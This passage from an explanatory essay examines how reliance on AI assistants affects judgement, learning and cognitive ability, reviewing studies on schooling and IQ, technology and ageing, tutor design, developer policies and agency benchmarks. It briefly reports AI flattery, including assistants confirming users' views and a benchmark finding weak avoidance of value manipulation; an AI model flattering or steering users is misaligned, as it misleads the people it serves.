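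The AI told these participants what they probably wanted to hear, which removed an opportunity to change their minds, but they didn't exactly hand their values over to it. Their friends might have flattered them too. The experiments compared two kinds of AI, so they show that flattery makes a difference, but not whether people would be better off taking their quarrels to someone they know.

### Good advice, taken and ignored

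In the first puzzle experiment, AI advice also improved people's decisions on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for people without it. Correct advice raised scores by 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered them by 14.

People also often ignore good advice. Shaw and Nave cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it afterwards, even though they would have done better using it. They also cite research by Logg and colleagues, which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. The same person can therefore trust a machine too much on one occasion and too little on another.

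Doctors sometimes trust AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources scored 76 percent, and those with only the usual sources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who could consult it must have overlooked or rejected much of the help it could have given. More deference would have improved their scores on these cases, though written cases leave out much of a doctor's work.

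Talking to an AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Participants gave their own reasons and got replies to them, which is much closer to debating the AI than to deferring to it. But the researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds. Someone who asks an assistant to confirm that his neighbours are spying on him may get a very different conversation, as some of Claude's users did.

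### When deference is reasonable

AI now answers many questions better than most people do, so insisting on one's own answer is often a mistake. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

Their results suggest how accurate an assistant has to be before people are better off having it. Let u be the share of puzzles people solve without it, r the share when it has the right answer, and w the share when it has the wrong one. If it is right with probability p, people with the assistant solve p × r + (1 − p) × w on average. This is more than u whenever

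p > (u − w) / (r − w).

In the first experiment this comes to (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36 percent. In the third experiment, it is about 53 percent for people who received pay and feedback, who were better at the puzzles. A capable person therefore needs a more accurate assistant than a beginner does, and an assistant that helps most people could still make an expert do worse. The calculation assumes that people would use the assistant in the same way however accurate it was, and that all mistakes are equally bad. If a wrong answer could cost Daniel a large fine, he should require the assistant to be much more accurate.

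He also has more to go on than the assistant's average record. It may be right about tax 95 percent of the time, but he has a letter with a different figure, which makes this answer much less likely to be right, and he could check it with one phone call. Deferring to the assistant on tax is reasonable until he has a specific reason to doubt it. Automation bias is ignoring that reason.

People also give up less by deferring to a chatbot when they are in a hurry, because their own answers are less likely to be right. In the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people without the chatbot solved 47 percent of the puzzles with no time limit, but only 33 percent when they had 30 seconds for each.

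Deferring to an AI model may be reasonable for each person but still bad for a group. If a hundred tax advisers each work out an answer, some will probably catch a mistake that the others make. If all of them defer to the same model, they will all make its mistakes, and nobody will have a different answer to compare. A firm could reasonably ask one adviser to work without the model even if her answers were slightly worse.

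### Moral questions

Daniel can check the assistant's tax figure with the tax office, but no comparable authority can tell him whether he is being selfish. An assistant can earn a reputation for being right about tax. It is much harder to establish that it deserves deference on family matters, because people who disagree about what brothers owe their sisters will also disagree about whether its advice has been good.

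The philosopher Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that people should aim at moral understanding, which includes grasping why an act is right, and that they can't get this just by taking someone's word for it. If Daniel agrees to sell only because the assistant told him to, he may do the right thing without seeing why, and he won't know what to do when his sister next asks for something. He also misses the practice of judging for himself, which is Vallor's worry about moral deskilling.

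*Who's in Charge?* similarly treats values as something each person has to discover for herself, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering her if it substitutes its judgement for hers. Applied strictly, this would make it risky to give a plain answer to almost any moral question. But a woman who describes how her husband hits her, and asks whether that is abuse, needs to hear that it is. She may have learned to put up with violence, and a reply that only asked her to explore her own values could leave her in danger. The study itself says that safety should come before empowerment for people in a crisis.

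Moral questions also depend on facts more than people tend to notice in a quarrel. Whether Daniel is being selfish depends partly on how badly his sister needs the money and what their mother said she wanted. He is also a poor judge of his own case, so he has good reason to listen to somebody else. He could ask the assistant for the strongest case for selling, or how the quarrel looks to his sister, and then decide for himself whether he has treated her badly. If he has, she will want him to apologize because he believes he was wrong, not because an assistant told him so.

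## Whether the losses reach general mental ability

A student who has AI do her algebra homework may never learn algebra. It would be much worse if she also became less able to concentrate, hold a number in mind or reason about something unfamiliar, because that would hurt her in every other subject and later at work. Most experiments on AI and learning test people only on the task that the AI did for them, so they can't show whether the harm extends to these general abilities.

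### Why basic abilities may resist change

Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities such as working memory to hold up better than skills, because psychologists have found them hard to improve. "Cognition is really hard to change," the psychologist Walter Boot told KFF Health News. People who practise a memory game usually get better at that game, but not at remembering or reasoning in general. According to a review that Cash and colleagues cite, when training does change how people think, it mostly helps them use their mental resources more efficiently and doesn't give them more. For example, someone might learn to remember a long string of digits by grouping them into dates, but still lose track of a long sentence.

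If practising one task doesn't strengthen working memory in general, giving up one task probably doesn't weaken it. This is a good argument about narrow tools such as calculators, which leave people plenty of other uses for their working memory.

But even if training doesn't raise an ability, disuse might still lower it. Similarly, extra oranges don't help a well-fed sailor, but months without fruit or vegetables will give him scurvy. Training studies add exercises to lives that are already full of mental work. They can't show what would happen to someone whose assistant removed much of that work by planning, reading and writing for her all day. Cash and colleagues claim only that basic abilities may be more resilient. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would harm those abilities.

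### What a year of school does

Schooling provides the best evidence that experience can change more than a single skill. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate what school does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies that tackled this problem in one of three ways:

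| What researchers compared | People | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with more and less education, adjusting for a test they took at about 12 | 51,645 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People who did and didn't have to stay in school longer after a change in the law | 456,963 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children of nearly the same age whose birthdays put them in different school years | 107,204 | 5.2 IQ points |

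The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. One of the legal changes was in Norway, which added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s. Municipalities made the change at different times, so some boys got the extra years only because of where they lived. Researchers used the boys' later army test scores to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school.

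Even the lowest estimate may be too high. Suppose two boys both score 110 at the age of 12, and one later goes to university. He is more likely than the other to have had a bad day when he took the test, so he might have scored higher as an adult even without university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks when researchers allow for such errors in test scores, though it describes the evidence on basic schooling as stronger. The highest estimate comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether their advantage lasted into adulthood. The middle estimate is the best guide, although one correction for unpublished results lowers it to about 1.4 points.

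In the studies of legal changes, an extra year of school raised scores by 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed that require no outside knowledge, so the gains weren't limited to what schools teach. Years of varied mental work therefore seem to have benefits that memory games don't, which weakens the argument based on the failure of that kind of training.

Suppose a child has an assistant do a fifth of her schoolwork for ten years, and this lowers her score as much as missing two years of school would. At 2 points a year, she would end up roughly 4 points lower than she otherwise would have. Nobody would notice this in one child, but it would matter across a country. This estimate could easily be wrong, though. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob don't know whether the gains from successive years add up. They also mention that school may raise scores by teaching concentration and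 self-control, which a child might still learn in class if an assistant did her homework.

### General ability or many skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor general ability, or *g*. School could raise test scores by raising *g*, or by teaching many separate skills that the tests use. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell which, because most of their studies reported scores on individual tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. Those with more education did better on particular tests, but not because their general ability had risen.

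This result supports Cash and colleagues, because it suggests that even years of schooling leave *g* largely unchanged. But it may not reassure the student much. If an assistant takes over her reading, writing, planning and calculating, she could fail to develop a dozen separate skills, and her daily life might then look much the same as if her general ability had declined.

Some skills may also help people develop others. *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie, Bates and Plomin, 2014) followed 1,890 pairs of twins from age 7 to 16. When one identical twin read better than the other, the better reader tended to score higher on later intelligence tests, including nonverbal ones. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so neither can easily explain the difference. An illness or a good teacher could still have affected both the reading and the later scores of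 one twin. If reading does improve reasoning, a child who has AI summarise every book may end up weaker at reasoning as well as at reading long books.

Adults who learned these skills before they had AI are probably safer. In the studies of legal changes, extra schooling benefited older people no less than younger ones, although most of the older people had left school decades earlier. Abilities that last 50 years after school are unlikely to vanish because someone uses a chatbot. However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the benefit may last because education leads people into complex jobs that keep their minds active. An assistant that took over the hard parts of those jobs might remove this protection.

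### Older people and their devices

People who began using computers and the internet as adults are now old enough to develop dementia. In *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, who were 69 years old on average when the studies began. They found that technology use was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although some researchers had feared that a lifetime of use would cause "digital dementia".

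People who used digital technology had 58 percent lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, for example, about 10 in 100 users would be. Users also had a 26 percent lower rate of cognitive decline over time. According to The Atlanta Voice's *Technology use lowers cognitive decline risks*, Scullin said that none of the 136 studies in the wider review linked technology use to a higher risk, although the results for social media were inconsistent.

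Much of this could be because healthier people use technology more. A man in the early stages of dementia may give up his computer because he keeps forgetting his password, and researchers who test him only once will find a man with a poor memory and no computer. The Atlanta Voice reports that 37 of the 57 studies tested people only once. The other 20 followed people for about six years on average, but dementia can develop over a longer period. Money may also matter, since people who can afford a laptop can usually afford better food and medical care.

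The association remained after Benge and Scullin adjusted for income, education and health, and their main results were the same when they used only the best studies. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and a slight decline that no doctor has noticed won't appear in medical records. Benge warns in Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn't Driving Dementia in Older Adults* that correlation is not causation.

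Tracking changes in people's online activities doesn't remove the problem. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that Americans who stopped shopping online lost memory faster, while those who started had a slower decline in orientation, which includes knowing the date. Online shopping could keep people alert, but people whose memory is failing are also likely to stop doing it. In *Digital Device Use, Risk of Cognitive Impairment, and Cognition*, a study of about 200 healthy older adults, hours spent on devices didn't significantly predict scores on mental tests.

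Even with these doubts, the studies are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary use of computers and phones has caused widespread dementia. If it had, at least some of them should have found more impairment among users. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because the people studied grew up without digital devices and often had to work hard to master them. Learning to use a new phone at 70 exercises the mind, whereas asking an AI assistant to fill in a form may reduce the need to think.

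### Cognitive reserve

Doctors have found Alzheimer's-like changes in the brains of people who showed no symptoms of dementia. One explanation is cognitive reserve, the brain's capacity to work around damage by using other networks. In their review of digital technology's harms, Žnidarič and colleagues cite evidence that people with more reserve are less likely to develop dementia, even when their brains show signs of Alzheimer's disease. People are thought to build this reserve through education, complex work and other demanding mental activity.

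Žnidarič and colleagues then argue that if technology replaces the struggle of learning and solving problems, people may build less reserve and have less protection as their brains age. Nobody has shown that offloading reduces reserve, and they say only that it "might theoretically accelerate age-related decline". As support, they cite research linking harmful patterns of technology use to stress, burnout and depression, but these aren't measures of reserve.

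Benge and Scullin use a similar theory to predict the opposite, suggesting that technology may create a "technological reserve" by encouraging activities that preserve people's minds. Each prediction could be right for some people. A retired teacher who uses an assistant to learn Italian gets more mental exercise than she would without it, but her neighbour may get less if he uses one to avoid reading his letters.

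Research on children and screens shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a technology. Žnidarič and colleagues describe studies that followed children for years and found that those with more screen time had lower scores, but the difference often shrank or disappeared when researchers adjusted for parents' education and the home environment. The type of use also mattered. In one study, children who played more video games gained more in intelligence over two years. In research on young adults, the spread of fast internet lowered scores for both knowledge and reasoning. None of this research isolates offloading, because a child with a screen may be playing, missing sleep or watching television during dinner.

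### Falling test scores

Average intelligence scores rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century, but they have since fallen in several countries. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 who took the army's test. Their later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), explains that average scores began to fall with men born after 1975. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared full brothers, which rules out the theory that scores fell because less intelligent families were having more children. Something in the men's environment must have changed, but the study doesn't identify whether it was technology or something else.

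Chatbots can't have started the fall in scores. The men born in 1975 reached military age in the early 1990s, and even the youngest men in the study reached it more than ten years before ChatGPT was released. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

The test itself may explain part of the fall in Norway. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports that the army has hardly changed its test since 1954, apart from updating the arithmetic questions in the 1960s and making them multiple choice in the 1990s. A word that was familiar in 1954 may now be rare, and a man who grew up with a calculator may be slower at sums without being worse at reasoning. Comparing brothers doesn't solve this, because the younger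 brother grew up later and may have taken a different version. Wahlkrantz and Melin recommend caution in drawing conclusions from these tests.

### The missing study

Nobody has yet followed habitual AI users for years and tested their basic abilities without AI. Žnidarič and colleagues found 22 recent experiments and surveys on AI's possible harms to thinking. None followed people for longer than a matter of weeks, and hardly any involved children.

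A useful study would test children's working memory, attention and reasoning before they began using AI regularly, and again every year or two. It would need several different tests of each ability to distinguish a general decline from the loss of one skill. It would also have to record whether the children used AI for explanations or just for answers. Researchers should reward effort on the tests, because people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues gave up sooner after using AI, and a child who gives up early can look less able than she is.

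The study would have to be large. If researchers randomly assigned children to use AI or not, and had no earlier scores to adjust for, they would need roughly 900 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 IQ points, or about 220 in each group to detect a difference of 4. They would need more if they assigned whole schools, because children at the same school tend to have similar scores.

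Few parents would agree to keep a child away from AI for ten years, and a child in the group without it could use a friend's phone. Researchers could instead copy the design of the Norwegian study of longer schooling. If an education authority introduced AI tutors in some districts several years before others, in an order chosen by lottery, researchers could compare children who had the tutors early with those who had them late. The comparison would show the effect of having a tutor at school, though it would probably miss most of the effect of the chatbots that children in every district already use at home.

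## Whether AI can be designed to help without weakening its users

Developers can't wait for a ten-year study of children before they decide how an assistant should behave. They have one encouraging result, from the Turkish high school. A tutor that gave hints avoided the harm to learning that the plain chatbot caused, though students learned no more with it than with a textbook.

### Hints, attempts and delays

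A tutor that gives hints before answers leaves the student to do the step she needs to practise. But good hints take preparation. The Turkish tutor had a list of the mistakes teachers expected, which an assistant lacks when somebody pastes in a question from an unknown course. Students can also keep asking for hints until the hints give away the answer. Ryan Baker and colleagues found in 2004 that students who exploited maths software in similar ways learned less than their classmates.

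An assistant can also ask for the user's own attempt before it answers. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for any step that makes people think before they accept a conclusion. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds on people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design showed the AI's advice only on request, another made people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the third made them wait for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation.

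But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who enjoyed such thinking less used the chatbot more, so cognitive forcing may be least effective for the people who rely on AI most.

Helping people reject wrong answers may also not help them learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) gave people similar decisions about food. Those who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing, even when they had to choose for themselves first. Those who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer from it made better decisions and learned. An assistant that asks users to try first and then gives the full answer may therefore catch some mistakes without teaching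 them much.

Study modes combine several of these methods. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar ones. The assistant asks what the student already knows, takes her through the problem in steps, and checks that she has understood. A study mode is mostly a set of standing instructions, like those given to the tutor in the Turkish experiment, so that experiment is a reasonable guide to what it can do. But a student using ChatGPT can turn study mode off when her homework is due, and the Turkish students couldn't switch from their tutor to the plain chatbot.

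### Practice without the assistant

With scheduled practice, people do some tasks alone and use the assistant as usual for the rest. Suppose a translator needs an hour to translate a page by hand and 15 minutes with an assistant. Ten pages take her two and a half hours with the assistant, or three and a quarter hours if she does one by hand, which is 30 percent longer. She gets some practice and finds out how well she still translates unaided. It is unclear how much practice she would need, since the Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI and may still have lost skill.

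A user could name the skills she wants to keep. If she listed French, the assistant would give her hints about French grammar but complete answers about her tax return. This design largely avoids the objection from paternalism, because she chose the extra effort herself and the design doesn't impose it on other users. The difficulty is that when she is tired and just wants the page done, that wish conflicts with her earlier choice.

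OpenAI has had to decide how firmly ChatGPT should hold users to limits they set for themselves. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the example, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, ChatGPT shouldn't ask whether to make an exception.

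The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, so that undoing the limit takes considerable effort. One question probably won't stop a tired translator from lifting it. A day's delay, like the gambler's, would, but it could also leave her without help while a client is waiting. She is best placed to choose between the two, so the assistant should let her set the delay as well as the skill it applies to.

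### What developers say they aim for

The clearest company policy on reliance is in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution defines acceptable reliance as the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

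The test of what a person would endorse on reflection is close to informed desire theorists' account of what is good for her. It is easy to apply when she has said what she wants to learn, but much harder when she has only typed a request, because Claude then has to guess what she would endorse. Anthropic also lets companies that build products on Claude restrict what it does, so a school could have it withhold finished essays from everyone.

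OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI takes supporting human agency to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". ChatGPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had therefore decided not to send it.

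Both companies therefore let the user decide in ordinary cases. They may differ when he has said nothing about his goals, since Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to infer that dependence is bad for him, while the passage from OpenAI's Spec puts more weight on not deciding for him. But a model trained on either document could raise the concern once and then do as he asks.

OpenAI is stricter about emotional dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that in October 2025 the company changed ChatGPT's default model to recognise when someone was treating it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive mental health conversations. Nobody outside the company had audited those figures,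 and they don't measure other kinds of dependence, such as a student's reliance on ChatGPT for algebra.

Models also don't always meet their developers' stated aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### What the benchmarks score

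*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent check. It tests whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and maintain social boundaries. Language models write and check the users' messages, and a language model also grades the assistants' replies.

The researchers found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. A single overall score would hide that weakness, which matters to anyone worried that a well-meaning assistant might steer its users. Greater capability and better instruction-following didn't consistently increase support for agency, so developers can't assume that the next model will fix the problem. The benchmark predates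 the current versions of both companies' documents, so its results can't show whether models comply with them.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, whose 1,229 questions cover seven domains. These are VanderWeele's five, his additional domain of financial and material stability, and faith and spirituality. Some questions have correct answers, and language models judge the replies to the rest. The best of the 28 models in the first round of testing scored 72 out of 100.

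The overall score is a geometric mean. If d₁ to d₇ are a model's scores on the seven dimensions, its overall score is

G = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7).

This method penalises uneven results. A model with six scores of 80 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of about 71 but a geometric mean of about 66. Raising the 20 to 40 would add about 7 points, while raising one of the 80s to 100 would add only about 2. A developer who wants a better score should work on the model's weakest dimension. That makes sense if a good life needs all seven dimensions, but an atheist may not agree that weak answers about faith should lower an assistant's score so much.

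Like VanderWeele's questionnaire, the benchmark has no separate dimension for knowledge or skill, so an assistant that did a student's algebra homework every night could still score well.

Both benchmarks score a model's responses but don't measure how those responses affect users. An assistant might get full marks for declining to write a student's essay and offering an outline instead, whether the student then learns to plan an essay or gets another company's assistant to write it.

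Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for studies that follow users over time to see whether an assistant builds their abilities or makes them dependent. Because such studies are slow, they also suggest short-term signs of progress, such as changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. A sense of competence seems an unreliable sign, because the Turkish students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Their suggestion of "scaffolded success" is more promising. By this measure, an assistant succeeds if it helps someone finish a task while building the skill she needs to do it alone later, or to supervise it expertly. Researchers can test whether she has gained that skill by taking the assistant away.

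### Changing how developers train models

Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to aim at flourishing throughout a model's development, instead of correcting it at the end. Their main proposals are:

| Stage | What developers would add |
|---|---|
| Setting goals | Tests of flourishing and moral reasoning, to guide everything that follows |
| Choosing data | More examples of considerate conversation and of different ethical traditions, with artificial examples where real ones are scarce |
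| Pre-training, when the model learns to predict text | Tests of its values at this stage, and changes to the data in response |
| Post-training, when developers shape its answers | Separate scores for different values, and examples that cover long relationships with users |
| Memory | A record of each user's goals that ranks long-term projects above impulsive requests |
| Agents | Objectives that cover longer periods, and rewards for cooperating with other agents |

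They want to start early because models acquire much of their behaviour in pre-training. They cite research in which tendencies from that stage came back after later training, more strongly in larger models. If a developer discouraged flattery only late in training, it might return.

Scoring an AI's replies separately for convenience and learning would help with homework requests. Suppose a finished solution scores 9 for convenience and 1 for learning, while a hint scores 5 for both. Both replies average 5, so training on the average would favor neither. With separate scores, a developer can require a minimum learning score when a student says she is preparing for an exam.

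But someone has to score the student's learning, and raters don't see how she does in her exam. Examples that cover a whole school year would be more informative than single replies, but they would be more expensive to collect and would include a lot of private information about children. Without such examples, a developer may train the model to write replies that look educational, whether or not they help students learn.

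The proposal on memory is the easiest to imagine in today's products, and it should most worry people who fear being overseen by AI. Laukkonen and colleagues describe memory systems as potential "curators of the user's flourishing". A system that files one wish under projects and another under impulses is already applying a judgment about how its user should live. Users should at least be able to see and correct how their wishes are filed.

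### "Write this essay for me"

Three people send an assistant the same request. The first is a 19-year-old history student who has an essay due on the causes of the First World War and will take an exam in June without AI. The second is a nurse who has just finished a night shift and owes her hospital a short essay reflecting on a patient's fall. The third is a man with dyslexia who can talk well about a novel he is studying in an evening class but needs hours to write his thoughts down. The five positions would have the assistant respond differently.

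| Position | Student | Nurse | Man with dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at flourishing | Offer questions and an outline, since she wants to pass in June | Ask what happened, write it up and let her get some sleep | Turn what he says aloud into an essay |
| Follow the user's choices | Write it, after mentioning the exam and the course's rules | Write it | Write it in whatever way he asks |
| Keep some capacities in human hands | Leave the reasoning to her and comment on her drafts | Leave the judgement about the fall to her and improve the prose | Leave the argument to him and take over the spelling |
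| Treat tools as extensions of the mind | Help her practise for an exam where she won't have it | Write from her own account, which she can check | Serve as a normal part of how he writes, in tests too |
| Beware the overseer | Ask for her argument before suggesting one | Keep her account out of any score that ranks staff | Read the text back so that he can restore his own words |

The positions differ least on the man with dyslexia. He already has something to say, and hardly anyone thinks his struggle with spelling is the valuable part of writing about a novel. They differ most on the student, because her course sets essays so that students practise building an argument. Even a liberal might refuse her if the course forbids AI, since her classmates are competing for the same grades with essays they wrote themselves.

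How much an assistant should write for the nurse depends on what her essay is for. If the hospital wants her to work out how to prevent the next fall, an essay based only on her one-line request would defeat that purpose and might include invented details about a patient. If the hospital just wants a form for its files, she loses almost nothing by letting the assistant write it. The assistant could also ask her three short questions about the fall and write from her answers, which would preserve most of the thinking and still let her get to sleep.

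The best response depends on what the essay is for, whether the user will later have to write without help, and what she wants to be able to do herself. It also depends on whether she already has an argument and whether anyone has forbidden AI. The request includes none of this information. The assistant could often tell the three people apart by asking "What is it for?", which would take the user a few seconds to answer.

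The student could lie and say she is a nurse. Demanding proof would catch some lies, but then the man would have to produce a medical diagnosis to get help with his spelling. He might also belong to more than one group, since he could have an exam of his own in June. It would be better for the assistant to accept what users tell it and let the college enforce the course's rules, which it can do with a supervised test.

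Memory would save the man from explaining himself every time, but the assistant would have to be careful about what it disclosed. Clubic describes another example from OpenAI's Spec, in which a user has told ChatGPT privately that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. Similarly, an assistant that writes to the man's teacher shouldn't mention his dyslexia unless he wants it to.

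### Who pays for the friction

Developers who know how to protect their users' skills may have little reason to do it. Companies earn money when people use their assistants more or renew their subscriptions, and the experiments on cognitive forcing suggest that people dislike the designs that protect them best. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. But it also charges for subscriptions to Claude and, in the same document, describes Claude as central to its commercial success.

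Irritating users even slightly, by giving hints instead of answers, can be expensive for a company. If the hints drove away an extra 2 percent of subscribers each month, the company would have about a fifth fewer after a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22), and a rival that simply gave answers could sign them up. The company is unlikely to lose money when users lose skill, because a student who fails an exam in June may blame the exam or herself rather than the assistant.

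Commercial incentives don't always favour making things easy for users. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every message, so it wants people to renew but not necessarily to talk for longer. People also pay for piano lessons and language courses that demand a lot of effort, because they want the result. A developer could sell a demanding assistant for the same reason if customers could see that it worked. At present they can easily see how quickly an assistant writes an essay, but not how using it will affect their own writing.

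Schools and hospitals can more easily demand evidence, because they buy for many people and care about results that their students and staff might neglect. A school could refuse to buy an AI tutor unless the supplier showed how well students did afterwards without it. That wouldn't stop a student from using a free chatbot at home. A law could require every assistant to start with hints when it helps children with homework. Companies then wouldn't lose customers to rivals that gave answers immediately, but the law would also burden children who have good reasons to want an answer.

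Publishing better evidence would be less intrusive. A company with a study mode could recruit student volunteers, offer the mode to a random selection of them, give the rest its ordinary assistant, and test them all unaided a month later. If it published the scores even when they were disappointing, parents and schools could compare assistants by what students learned.
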